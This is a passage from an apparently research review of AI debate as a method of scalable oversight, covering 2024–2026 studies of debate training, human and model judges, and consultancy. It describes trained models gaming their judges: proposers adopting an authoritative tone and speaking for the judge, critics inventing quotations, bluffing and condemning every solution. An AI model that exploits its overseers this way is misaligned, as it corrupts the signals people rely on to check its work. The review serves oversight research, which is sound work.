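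Engels and colleagues consider this promising, because more capable debaters did not fool the judge more often. But the result does not support the "too weak" defence. A debater's rating in this game rises when judges go wrong more often after reading its debates, so ratings would have fallen if stronger debaters had helped judges. Khan and colleagues had found that stronger debaters did help judges on QuALITY. However, Engels and colleagues used 20 questions per dataset, so they could easily have missed a gain of a few points, and their strongest debater was a version of GPT-4o from early 2025.

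They then estimated how often oversight would succeed at different capability gaps, including when developers proceed in steps, with a trusted model overseeing a slightly stronger one that then oversees the next. Every step has to succeed. At a gap of 400 Elo points, where the stronger model would win about 91% of direct comparisons, the estimate was 51.7% for debate and between 9% and 14% for the other three games. Elasky and colleagues note that debate had the highest success rate of the four, but a judge that tossed a coin would succeed 50% of the time in the debate game and almost never in the others. The estimates generally fell as the gap widened, and debate's approached 50%.

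The 400-point figure is an extrapolation. The tested models spanned only 274 points, and the calculation assumes that the fitted lines stay straight beyond that range. The debaters' line is almost flat, so the low estimate for debate is probably due more to weak judges than to debaters becoming better at deceiving them.

A stronger critic can therefore help a judge by knowing more, but the same gap can make it harder for the judge to tell when the critic is wrong. Elasky and colleagues mostly used judges one size or one version below the debaters. They did not test the same transcripts on progressively weaker judges, which would show where the gain turns into a loss.

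## Reinforcement learning in debate and the exploitation of the judge

Elasky and colleagues used critics that had not been trained to win. Rewarding a critic for winning can teach it to say whatever persuades the judge, whether or not it is true. In 2026, two teams trained debaters with reinforcement learning, and a third used a less resource-intensive substitute for training. These teams tested whether a model trained through debate gives better answers, whereas earlier studies tested whether a judge who reads a debate picks the right answer more often.

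### From better verdicts to better answers

Arnesen and colleagues trained debaters to defend answers they were given. In the 2026 experiments, a proposer writes its own solution to an open question, a critic attacks it, and the judge's verdict is the proposer's reward. If right solutions survive criticism more often than wrong ones, training should push the proposer towards right solutions. This setup is closer to the 2018 proposal by Irving and colleagues.

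Training can work even with a poor judge. Reinforcement learning typically compares several attempts at the same problem and reinforces those that earn more than the average, so a judge that is equally harsh on every attempt does little damage. Suppose, with invented figures, that 70 of 100 solutions are right. A lenient judge accepts 95% of the right solutions and 85% of the wrong ones, while a harsh judge accepts 30% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones. The lenient judge is 71% accurate and the harsh judge only 48%. But the harsh judge would probably train the better model, because it accepts right solutions 20 percentage points more often than wrong ones, compared with 10 points for the lenient judge.

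Conversely, a judge may be fairly accurate at first, but training may then teach the proposer to write the kinds of wrong solution that the judge accepts.

### The DeepMind experiment

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied this second problem. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model's verdict replaces the human rating used in RLHF. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a frozen judge. The judge alone could solve 66.7% of the held-out problems. The model in training started slightly below that accuracy and soon surpassed it.

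The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school pupils. The researchers used the known answers to measure accuracy but not to train the models, except in one run that serves as an upper bound.

| Protocol | What the judge reads | What earns the proposer a reward |
|---|---|---|
| One player | The problem and the solution | Verdicts that the answer is correct |
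| Two turns | The same, plus a critique | The same |
| Three turns | The same, plus the proposer's rebuttal | The same |
| Ceiling | No judge | Matching the known answer |

The judge gave eight separate verdicts on each transcript. If six of them favoured the proposer, the proposer received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25. A single model played both roles under different prompts, and it could reason privately before writing in either role. Training updated the model on its play in both roles at once.

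### A judge who learns nothing while the proposer learns

To follow the judge over time, Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how closely verdicts track the truth:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of correct solutions the judge accepts, and FN is the number it rejects. TN is the number of incorrect solutions it rejects, and FP is the number it accepts. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness scores 0.

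In another invented case, 70 of 100 solutions are again right. Early in training the judge accepts 63 right solutions and 12 wrong ones, so the proposer's average reward is 0.75 and the MCC is 0.53. Later it accepts 68 right solutions and 27 wrong ones, which raises the reward to 0.95 and lowers the MCC to 0.15, although the proposer is no better at mathematics.

In the one-player runs, reward kept rising and the MCC fell steadily, while accuracy peaked and then declined. The proposer learned to rely on unjustified shortcuts, use an authoritative tone and speak for the judge. By 30% of the way through training, it spoke for the judge in about 90% of its solutions. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to about 500, and often just repeated the proposer's steps.

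In one of the problems, a secretary always types the letter on top of a pile. Nine letters arrive in order during the day, and letter 8 has been typed before lunch. The question is how many typing orders are possible after lunch. The correct answer is 704, because the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or it may arrive at any point in the afternoon. The proposer assumed that letter 9 would arrive straight after lunch and be typed first, counted the subsets of the other seven letters and answered 128. The judge repeated the proposer's argument, called it sound and accepted it.

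With a critic, the MCC stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy rose and then plateaued. In one debate, the proposer had to find the smallest value of an expression, which depended on when a cubic equation has three positive roots, but the proposer used a condition that is necessary and not sufficient. In fewer than 100 words, the critic pointed out that the equation has only one real root at the value the proposer had chosen, and the judge rejected the solution.

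### How large the gain was

At its peak, the model trained in two-turn debate solved 74.74% of the held-out problems. The one-player model reached 72.63%, and the model trained on known answers reached 77.30%. Here the performance gap recovered uses the accuracy of the trained model, with one-player training as the floor:

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 45%

The estimate that debate recovers 45% of the gap is much less certain than debate's lead. The limits that Kenton and colleagues give imply a 95% interval of roughly 0.7 to 3.5 points for the lead. The ceiling comes from a single run, and moving it to either end of its interval would change the share of the gap recovered to about 34% or 66%. Kenton and colleagues also note that they treated several attempts at one problem as independent, which makes all of these intervals too narrow.

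They consider whether accuracy lasts more important than how high it peaks, and for practical purposes they are right. Anyone who needs a judge has no answer key, so they cannot tell when accuracy has peaked and stop training at that point. A one-player model that kept training would end up well below 72.63%.

However, the debate runs also learned more slowly, because the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two roles stable and only about half of each batch trained the proposer's solutions. This may explain some of the delay before the judge's verdicts deteriorated, and the paper describes no one-player run at the lower rate that would test this. But when Kenton and colleagues matched proposers and critics from different stages of training, both roles had mostly stopped improving by about 40% of the way through, which is some evidence that the debaters were not slowly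 heading towards the same deterioration.

Results in Wang's (2026) *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* also challenge the claim that exploitation gets worse when the judge is weaker than the model in training. Wang trained two very small models on school mathematics against eight frozen judges, with no critic, in 12 pairings. No pairing raised held-out accuracy by more than four points on average, although the judges accepted more and more answers. By the end, a judge with 1.5 billion parameters accepted 98% to 99% of wrong solutions, whereas a 7-billion-parameter judge from the same family accepted about half. How much training exploited a judge depended on how well that judge could tell right answers from wrong ones at the start. With only 12 pairings, Wang could not separate this effect from that of the gap between judge and model, and nearly all the judges were at least as large as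 the models they judged. But if the judge's quality matters most, a better critic would only partly make up for a poor judge.

### The critic also learned to exploit the judge

Kenton and colleagues had to restrict the critic to get these results. In early experiments without a word limit, the judge favoured length, so critiques grew much longer, the critic won on almost every problem and the proposer's accuracy collapsed. The researchers then limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalised the critic for going over. They think debate training leads to exploitation of the judge unless something restrains the players.

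This is a problem for the "too weak" defence. The unrestricted critic had a much higher win rate, the usual measure of debating strength, and training went worse as a result. A defender could reply that a critic can win more often without finding more errors, but debate training rewards winning. The word limit also has a drawback, since a critic with 100 words may be unable to explain a subtle mistake.

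The limits did not make the critic honest. The standard prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. By the end it rarely conceded, and it behaved the same way whether its prompt asked for honesty or for the strongest possible attack. It sometimes objected to real gaps in the reasoning and sometimes quibbled about the wording of the problem.

In a blog post about the work, Kenton and colleagues argue that a one-sided critic is acceptable because developers would keep only the proposer's first answer and discard the rest of the debate. The critic's job is to attack as hard as it can, like a lawyer who argues a case regardless of its merits. Kenton and colleagues were nevertheless disappointed by the emphatic but empty attacks in the transcripts, and list these attacks among the main problems to solve.

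Using one model for both roles also creates a difficulty. The safety case outlined by Buhl and colleagues relies on the hope that training on debate teaches a model to be honest. In this experiment, the same model learned to give better answers as the proposer and to find fault with correct answers as the critic. Kenton and colleagues did not test whether learning to fault correct answers affects what the model does outside debates.

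They tested what the critic knew by freezing the solutions and training the critic using the correct answers. When they rewarded it for classifying solutions as right or wrong, it learned to do so reasonably well. When they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. The critic could learn to recognise errors, so its knowledge of mathematics was not the main obstacle. The judge may have been too hard to persuade, or its verdicts too noisy to learn from.

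### A weaker judge needs the rebuttal

Three-turn debate was no better than two-turn debate with the standard judge. To see whether this depended on the judge, Kenton and colleagues turned off its private reasoning and limited its response to fewer than 50 words. The judge could then hardly solve the problems itself, so it had to rely on what the debaters wrote.

With this weaker judge, verdicts remained most reliable in three-turn debate, less reliable in two-turn debate and least reliable with one player. The accuracy of the proposer's answers followed the same order. Three-turn debate with the weak judge was nearly as accurate as two-turn debate with the standard one. This is one of the few cases in which replies helped, as they had added little or nothing in earlier experiments by Arnesen and colleagues and by Elasky and colleagues.

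This case is not very reassuring. The two-turn critic often bluffed, for example by inventing quotations from the solution, and the weak judge was easily swayed. In the three-turn version, the proposer answered with accusations and emphatic language, yet the judge paid more attention to the mathematics. Letting both sides exaggerate may have cancelled out some of the effect of the exaggeration.

In another test, the researchers told the proposer to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, and accuracy recovered to about its usual peak in both one-player training and debate. They also told the critic to mislead the weak judge. The critic kept inventing errors and the judge's verdicts got worse, but the proposer's accuracy still improved by about as much as before. Kenton and colleagues call this a relatively mild stress test, because a model that has merely been told to mislead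 may easily give up the attempt.

### Better answers and worse verdicts

A smaller team working at about the same time found that the debaters' answers improved while the judge's verdicts got worse. The debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba, and the judge was Llama 3.1 8B. The problems came from the harder levels of MATH, a set of competition questions. A training run cost about $250.

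The team compared one-player training, which it called consultancy, with two kinds of debate. In the shorter kind, the critic replied once to the proposer's solution. In the longer kind, the proposer then wrote a rebuttal and the critic made a final statement. In a fourth run, the team trained the proposer on the known answers.

With the Llama judge, accuracy rose in every run. Both kinds of debate ended with accuracy between that of the one-player run and that of the run trained on known answers, as the team had predicted. When the judge was the same Qwen model as the debaters, the four runs hardly differed. That judge could already tell right solutions from wrong ones almost perfectly at the start, so a critic could add little.

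In the longer debates, however, the Llama judge's verdicts became much less accurate after the first 50 training steps, as it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive terms. In the longer version, it appeared to agree at first and saved its attack for the final statement, when the proposer could no longer answer. The trend was slower and milder with the Qwen judge.

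The proposer kept improving anyway. As with the harsh judge in the invented example above, training still works when most solutions fail, as long as the better ones fail less often. The team drew a similar conclusion and suggested that developers who only want good answers might tolerate such a critic. But the team also thought the exploitation might be its most important result.

The researchers listed several reasons for caution:

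- The published curves come from a single random seed, though the team says other runs looked similar.
- They had hoped for a positive result and put more work into the prompts for debate than into those for the one-player baseline.
- They had no run with a critic that stayed fixed, so they could not show that training the critic helped.
- They used one dataset with clear-cut answers.

Kenton and colleagues add that the Qwen model could already solve most of these problems, which they think is why the team handicapped it by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. Some of the rise in accuracy may therefore come from the model learning to work within that limit. This would apply to every run, though, so it does not explain why debate beat the one-player baseline.

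Both experiments rewarded the critic for every rejection, but only the Qwen team saw its judge's verdicts collapse in the main comparison. The word limits probably explain part of the difference. The judge probably does too, since DeepMind's weakened judge was also easily swayed in two-turn debates. Who speaks last may also matter. DeepMind's weak judge did better in three-turn debates, where the proposer spoke last, while the Qwen team's verdicts collapsed in a longer format where the critic did. The Qwen team considered giving the critic the last word a flaw in the protocol, and suggested having both sides make their final statements at the same time or penalizing the critic when the proposer exposes a baseless objection. They did not know whether these changes would hold up or whether new exploits would keep appearing.

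### Selecting critiques instead of training critics

Training runs are expensive, and it is hard to tell from them which player is responsible for an improvement. The research group Arcadia Alignment tried a substitute for training in *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (Gould, Martin and colleagues, 2026). For each question, a model writes 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and sometimes 20 rebuttals to each critique. For every combination, a weaker judge estimates the probability that the solution is right.

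The researchers can then calculate what stronger selection would do, without generating anything more. If they draw n solutions at random from a pool of N and keep the one with the highest score, the chance of ending up with the solution ranked k from the bottom is

(k/N)^n − ((k − 1)/N)^n

With 50 solutions and a single draw, each has a 2% chance of being selected. With ten draws, the top-ranked solution has an 18% chance and the next one 15%. The same formula works for the critic, with the ranking reversed because the critic wants the lowest score. A solution's value is its average score against the critic's choices, and the proposer then selects among solutions by that value. Arcadia Alignment reports how often the selected solution is correct.

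This version, unlike the best-of-N selection in Khan and colleagues' study, works out both players' choices against each other. It costs about 500 dollars per question with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the debater, so there were only 28 questions. They covered programming contests, coloured-grid puzzles from ARC-AGI-1 and formal proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step.

Selecting solutions against the judge alone sometimes made them worse. On the programming questions, the judge approved more of the selected solutions, but fewer of them were correct. Adding a critic reversed this. Adding a rebuttal helped further on programming and the grid puzzles but hurt results on the Lean proofs. Debate also improved results on programming and puzzles more than giving the proposer a similar amount of extra text to think in.

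One of the researchers reported in a follow-up comment that averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary critiques helped a great deal. Choosing the most damaging critique, which is the adversarial part of debate, made almost no difference compared with using an ordinary one, except on programming questions with a rebuttal.

A stronger critic helped on half of the ten programming questions, but one of these also shows the limits of selecting for persuasion. The proposer had guessed a formula for the expected length of a random walk on a star-shaped tree. A weak critique tested the smallest case, with two arms, calculated 6 steps and concluded that the formula, which also gives 6, happened to be right for that case. The judge gave the solution a 59% chance of being correct. The strongest critique calculated 4 steps for the same case and called the formula wrong, and the judge's estimate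 fell to zero. The correct number is 5, so the judge was right to reject the formula, but the critique that convinced it contained an arithmetic error.

Arcadia Alignment says its results do not settle whether improving the critic helps. Estimates become noisier as selection concentrates on a few critiques, so the method could miss a small gain. The debaters also had no private reasoning, so critics had to search for flaws in front of the judge and looked unreliable when their first guesses failed.

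### Why a fixed critic helped in one experiment and not the other

In early runs of the DeepMind experiment, Kenton and colleagues found that training with frozen critics did about as well as one-player training or worse. They concluded that the critic has to train alongside the proposer. Arcadia Alignment's critics were also fixed, but they helped.

The most likely reason is that reinforcement learning gives the proposer time to adapt. Best-of-N can only choose among solutions that the model already writes, one question at a time. A model in training carries what works on one problem over to the next, so it can learn to beat a fixed critic just as it can a fixed judge. Another of DeepMind's results supports this. When the researchers trained the one-player model on only a fifth of the problems, its ability to persuade the judge carried over to new problems much better than its mathematical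 skill did. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses are similar from one problem to the next. A trick that defeats a fixed critic would probably work on new problems too.

The critics also differed. Arcadia Alignment's prompts forbade the critic to concede, whereas DeepMind's critic often conceded early in training and stopped only because of the reward. If the frozen critics conceded as often as this one did at first, they contributed little, and co-training may have helped partly by making the critic argue back, which a better prompt could also have done.

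Averaging may matter too. Arcadia Alignment's calculation treats an ordinary critic as the average of 50 critiques, while a critic in a training run normally writes one critique per attempt, so its random errors affect the reward. Training against a fixed critic that writes several critiques of each solution could test this with few resources.

None of these explanations is certain, because the evidence on both sides is limited. Kenton and colleagues mention the frozen critics in one sentence, without figures, and call the experiments preliminary. Arcadia Alignment used 28 questions, and it considers success with best-of-N necessary but not sufficient for success in training.

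### Do these results rescue the earlier null results?

The results of training with debate mostly address a different question from the early studies, which measured how often a judge was right after reading arguments. A judge could have gained nothing from debate in 2023 and still have provided a useful training signal. The Qwen team's judge got worse at judging while the model it was training got better. An improvement in the proposer's answers therefore cannot show that the judges in the early studies would have done better with stronger debaters.

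The DeepMind result comes closest to explaining away the early null results when compared with the same laboratory's 2024 experiments, in which debate gave judges little or no help on problems they could see in full. In 2026, debate did help on problems that were fully visible to the judge. But the 2024 baseline was the judge answering alone, while the 2026 baseline was a model trained against the judge with no critic. The models, problems and format had also changed. Kenton and colleagues say that debate's main benefit emerges during training, as the proposer starts to find the judge's weaknesses, a stage that experiments with prompted models do not reach.

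This gives defenders of debate a better reply than the claim that the debaters were too weak. They can say that the early tests measured verdicts before anyone had trained a model to exploit the judge, so the tests missed the situation in which a critic is most useful. This reply does not depend on debater strength, and it accepts the null results for the conditions tested. But it rests on a gain of about two points on one kind of mathematics, which Kenton and colleagues obtained only after they stopped the critic from writing too much.

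## Human judges and language-model judges

Weak judges could explain the early null results just as weak debaters could. A judge might fail to use a good argument, or a language model might judge so differently from a person that its verdicts are little evidence about human oversight. But the use of model judges can explain only some of the null results. Radhakrishnan used model judges, as did Kenton and colleagues, but people judged the debates in both of Parrish and colleagues' experiments and in Michael and colleagues' GPT-4 experiment.

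In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) gave human and model judges debates on the same questions, which is one way to find out how much the kind of judge matters. Their debaters were much stronger than those in the early studies. The result for people is encouraging, but the contrast with models is less clear than the title suggests.

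### Strong debaters and no hidden text

The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and neither had a source text to quote from. There were ten questions on each of ten scientific and technological topics, such as exascale computing and images of black holes. Each question offered a true statement and a false one. Debates lasted three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn.

One question is about American policy on supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s. The true statement is that the United States banned such flights, and the false one is that it funded exploratory research and gave up. The debater defending the true statement cites Concorde, which entered commercial service in 1976, and a ban introduced in 1973. Its opponent argues that nobody can ban something that does not functionally exist. The rules required each debater to argue from a general belief that matched its statement,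 so the opponent had to deny that reliable supersonic airliners had ever existed.

The researchers recruited people through the website Prolific and kept 507 responses across five experiments. Before seeing any arguments, participants chose between two general statements about the topic and then between the two specific ones. The researchers balanced the groups so that roughly half the participants began with the right general belief.

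They wrote the statements themselves, and no expert checked them. At least one "true" belief, that 3D printing has enabled the fabrication of human organs, is debatable.

### Debate and consultancy compared directly

Of the 92 people in the main debate condition, 38 (41.3%) chose the right statement before the debate and 53 (57.6%) did afterwards (p = 0.028 after correction for multiple tests). Another 80 people questioned a consultant who argued for one of the two statements, and the number who chose correctly went from 41 (51.3%) to 39 (48.8%).

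These results compare each group with its own starting point. After the arguments, the debate group scored 8.9 points higher than the other group, with a 95% interval from about 6 points lower to 24 points higher. The debate group had started ten points lower, which could easily happen by chance with groups this small. Its larger gain is hard to interpret because it had more wrong answers to correct.

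In two other experiments from the same study, participants read a debate alone before discussing it with other judges. Including their verdicts from before the discussion brings the debate total to 324 people, whose accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. The debate and consultancy groups then have similar starting accuracy, and debate's lead is 9.9 points, with an interval from about −2 to 22. The consultancy group is still too small to settle whether debate works better. The conditions also seem to have been separate surveys, with average pay of £11.48 an hour for consultancy and £16.93 for the main debate condition, so the groups may differ in other ways.

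The changes of mind are more informative. Consultancy led 18 of the 41 people who started with the right answer (44%) to abandon it, whereas debate led 25 of 157 (16%) to do so, a difference of more than three standard errors. Debate was no better at correcting mistakes, since it corrected 35% of wrong answers and consultancy corrected 41%. Its advantage was that it led fewer people away from right answers. Consultancy misled more people partly because consultants were assigned the wrong answer about half the time.

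Consultancy also made people more confident but not more accurate. Their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100, compared with 58 to 68 in the main debate condition.

After a debate between very capable models, people were right on about 60% of questions. Khan and colleagues' human judges, who could rely on verified quotations, were right 88% of the time. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, people who began with the wrong general belief were still right less than half the time after every protocol.

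### Did the model judges have room to improve?

Carro and colleagues also tested five commercial models as judges without telling them what to believe. The table's counts come from the paper's percentages, and the row for people who read debates pools the three experiments.

| Judge | Right before | Right after | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 48% | 59% | 25 of 157 (16%) | 58 of 167 (35%) |
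| People, consultancy | 51% | 49% | 18 of 41 (44%) | 16 of 39 (41%) |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 85% | 90% | 2 of 168 (1%) | 13 of 30 (43%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash, debate | 93% | 96% | 0 of 184 (0%) | 6 of 14 (43%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, debate | 92% | 91% | 11 of 180 (6%) | 10 of 16 (63%) |
| GPT-4o, debate | 86% | 85% | 11 of 171 (6%) | 8 of 27 (30%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85% | 79% | 17 of 162 (10%) | 5 of 28 (18%) |

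Only GPT-5.2's gain was significant (p = 0.044). Claude Sonnet 4's loss narrowly missed significance (p = 0.068). This judge did no better after debate than after consultancy, which lowered its score from 84% to 77%.

A judge that starts at 85% accuracy can gain at most 15 points, and a gain of a few points is hard to detect with fewer than 200 verdicts. But there was some room to improve, since GPT-5.2 cut its errors by more than a third. A ceiling effect also cannot explain why Claude Sonnet 4 got worse.

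A high starting point also matters because a judge that is usually right has more right answers to lose. If a judge started at 85% accuracy and, like the people who read debates, abandoned 16% of its right answers and corrected 35% of its wrong ones, its accuracy would fall to about 77%, a bigger drop than Claude Sonnet 4's. If GPT-4o had started at 48% and changed its mind at its actual rates, it would have risen to about 61%, slightly higher than the people did.

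The rates would probably change, because the few questions that GPT-4o gets wrong are likely to be hard. Still, much of the apparent difference between people and models could come from how accurate they were before the debate. Every model in the table was more accurate after a debate than people were, including the one whose accuracy fell.

Carro and colleagues tried to even out the starting points by instructing the models to hold either the true or the false general belief. This lowered the models' initial accuracy to 50–54%. Gemini 2.5 Pro then gained 9.9 points from debate and GPT-4o gained 7.1. Both gains were significant and not far from the gain among people. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash gained about one point each, and Claude Sonnet 4 lost 1.5.

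A model instructed to hold a belief is very different from a person who holds one. The instructions told judges to rely only on the assigned belief and the arguments, not on their general knowledge, but also to change their minds if the reasons were strong enough. The accuracy of GPT-5.2 judges assigned a false belief fell from 17% to 6% after they read the debates. These judges may have been playing the assigned role more thoroughly, and the researchers acknowledge that the conflicting instructions could explain some of their results.

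### GPT-4o and three small judges

Valentine said it would count against debate if GPT-5 debaters could not improve a GPT-4 judge on fully visible questions. In a fairly close version of that test, copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated before a GPT-4o judge, and the judge's accuracy fell by 1.5 points, with an interval from about six points worse to three points better.

This is weak evidence against debate, because Valentine wanted questions that the debaters could answer much better than the judge. GPT-4o was already right 86% of the time, so the debaters could be at most 14 points more accurate. Carro and colleagues did not report how often Claude Opus 4.5 would have been right on its own. GPT-4o is also a later model than the judge Valentine had in mind. A stricter test would use only questions on which GPT-4o is close to chance and the debater is nearly always right.

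The three small open models did worse. After debates, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 74% to 63%, Qwen2.5-7B's from 68% to 59%, and Gemma 3 4B's from 72% to 48%, though only Gemma's fall was significant. The order of the arguments explains much of this. The researchers showed each debate twice, once with the correct side first and once with it second. Llama was right 83% of the time when the correct side came first and 42% when it came second. For Gemma, the figures were 68% and 27%.

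Gemma therefore chose the side presented first 68% of the time when that side was right and 73% of the time when it was wrong. The content of the debate made almost no difference to its verdicts. Averaging over both orders keeps this bias from favouring either side, but it doesn't make the judge use the arguments. More skilful debaters probably wouldn't help such a judge, so a null result from this kind of judge is poor evidence about either debaters or debate.

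Larger models are less prone to this. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no significant order effect in the same experiment. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) compared eight model judges on other tasks and found that the more accurate ones changed their verdicts less often when the order changed, though order affected all of them. The direction of the bias also varies. In the earlier *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment*, Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured the second debater when that debater could read the first one's argument before replying.

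### Covid-19 claims and people with firm beliefs

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) reported more favourable results for both human and language-model judges. The study used 121 true or false claims about Covid-19, such as that homemade cloth masks block viral aerosols less well than surgical ones. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant, and could cite both accurate and misleading web pages, which the judges could not open. Human judges could question the debaters or the consultant after each round.

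Half of the 68 human judges held mainstream views. The other half believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks did not work. Each protocol produced 448 sessions.

| Judges | Before → after debate | Before → after consultancy | Debate's lead afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% | 10.1 points |
| Mainstream beliefs | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 56.0% | about 15 points |
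| Sceptical beliefs | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% | 4.7 points (p = 0.2) |

Debate helped both groups by about seven points. Its lead over consultancy was larger among people with mainstream beliefs because consultancy harmed their judgments. In 140 sessions where a consultant argued against a judge's correct initial answer, judges of both kinds kept that answer only 49% of the time.

As in Carro and colleagues' experiments, debate mainly helped people keep their right answers. Among people with mainstream beliefs, debate corrected 43% of wrong answers and consultancy 42%, but debate led them to abandon only 13% of their right answers, compared with 36% for consultancy. Two studies with different debaters, topics and participants found almost the same pattern, which makes it more believable than either result alone.

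The size of debate's lead is less certain. All 68 people did the consultancy sessions first, and the researchers then selected 51 of them for the debate sessions, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained themselves well. The debate judges were therefore more careful as a group and already had practice. They were only slightly better informed at the start (63.2% against 61.4%), but careful readers might gain more from any set of arguments. Comparing the protocols using only the 51 people who did both would remove the effect of selection but not of practice.

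### Models playing the judges

Rahman and colleagues also had models judge debates and consultancies on the Covid claims. Some judges were plain GPT-4o or Qwen2.5-7B, and others were GPT-4o given a persona copied from a human participant, including that person's age, politics and answers about Covid-19.

After debates, the persona judges were right 78.5% of the time if the debaters knew the persona and 77.3% if they did not. Human judges were right 70.1% of the time, plain GPT-4o 69.8% and Qwen 70.7%. Every kind of judge was more accurate after debate than after consultancy, by as much as 19 points for Qwen. The researchers concluded that judges with personas could help supervise advanced models.

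Oddly, GPT-4o became more accurate when it played people, half of whom held mistaken beliefs. The persona judges did not imitate these people well. They agreed with the human verdict on 66.1% of debates, slightly less often than plain GPT-4o did (67.9%). Two judges who are right 70% and 78% of the time would agree about 61% of the time even if their mistakes were unrelated. A persona judge's verdict therefore gives little indication of which claims will mislead the person it is based on.

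### Why the two studies differ on model judges

Part of the disagreement arises because the teams emphasise different comparisons. Carro and colleagues compared model judges' answers before and after the debate, while Rahman and colleagues mainly compared debate with consultancy. Debate can beat consultancy without beating the judge alone, as in several of Kenton and colleagues' experiments. But the different comparisons do not explain all of the disagreement, because Claude Sonnet 4 gained nothing from debate even compared with consultancy.

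The questions probably matter more. GPT-4o answered most of the science and technology questions correctly before the debate, so the debaters could add little. It did worse on the Covid claims, judging only about 70% correctly even after a debate. Rahman and colleagues' debaters could also draw on web pages that the judges had not seen. This makes their set-up closer to the hidden-text setting, where debate has usually helped model judges, although in that setting a program could verify quotations.

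The role-playing judges also received different instructions. Carro and colleagues told their judges to set aside general knowledge. Rahman and colleagues gave theirs a persona but, at least in the consultancy version, also asked them to be analytical and objective. This would let GPT-4o use what it knew while playing a sceptic, which may help explain why its accuracy held up. Carro and colleagues likewise suggest that the difference may come from how strongly the assigned beliefs overrode the models' own knowledge.

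The debaters' strength is an unlikely explanation. Claude Opus 4.5 is far more capable than GPT-4o, yet the study with the weaker debaters found the clearer benefit for model judges. Carro and colleagues used the same debaters throughout, so they could not test whether stronger debaters help. Rahman and colleagues tested stronger and weaker debaters with the same judges and report that GPT-4o's verdicts after debate depended on the debaters' strength. But comparing a strong model with a weak one cannot show whether accuracy keeps rising as debaters improve.

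### What each kind of judge can tell us about the other

Null results with model judges are poor evidence about human oversight when the model already knows most of the answers or is swayed by the order of the arguments. This is part of the problem with Kenton and colleagues' 2024 null results on fully visible questions, because their strongest judge was the same model as the debaters. People did gain on fully visible questions in Carro and colleagues' study, so null results with model judges do not show that people would gain nothing.

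However, their gain may not extend to every kind of question. The participants lacked facts that the debaters could supply, much as a quotation supplies part of a hidden story. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it provides missing information. Their questions did not require long chains of reasoning, so the result may not apply to supervising a model that reasons better than its overseer.

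Success with human judges is also a poor guide to whether debate will work with model judges, which all the debate training runs of 2024 to 2026 relied on for rewards. People and models have different weaknesses as judges. For example, a person may never have heard of exascale computing, while a model may have read about it widely. In both human studies, the debaters had only been prompted to argue, so the results do not show how well people would resist a debater trained to exploit their mistakes.

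People and models also differ in how much adding judges helps. When Carro and colleagues took majority votes among groups of three human judges, accuracy after debate was 62.5%. Three people who are each right 58.6% of the time and make unrelated mistakes would reach about 63%, so the participants' errors seem to have been largely independent. Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 with assigned beliefs gained only about three points from debate and voting together, a difference that was not significant. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* attributes the small benefit of model juries to models making the same mistakes.

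In *Debatable Intelligence* (2025), some models agreed with human raters on the quality of debate speeches about as closely as the raters agreed with one another. But people can agree that a speech is good without knowing whether its conclusion is true.

In Kenton and colleagues' logic puzzles, the model judge often ignored a flaw that a debater had pointed out. These puzzles would be a good test of whether the judge or the debate protocol was weak. If people read the same transcripts and chose correctly, the model judge would be at fault. If they also chose wrongly, stronger debaters would have to explain the flaw better, or the judges would need training like that George and colleagues gave GPT-3.5.
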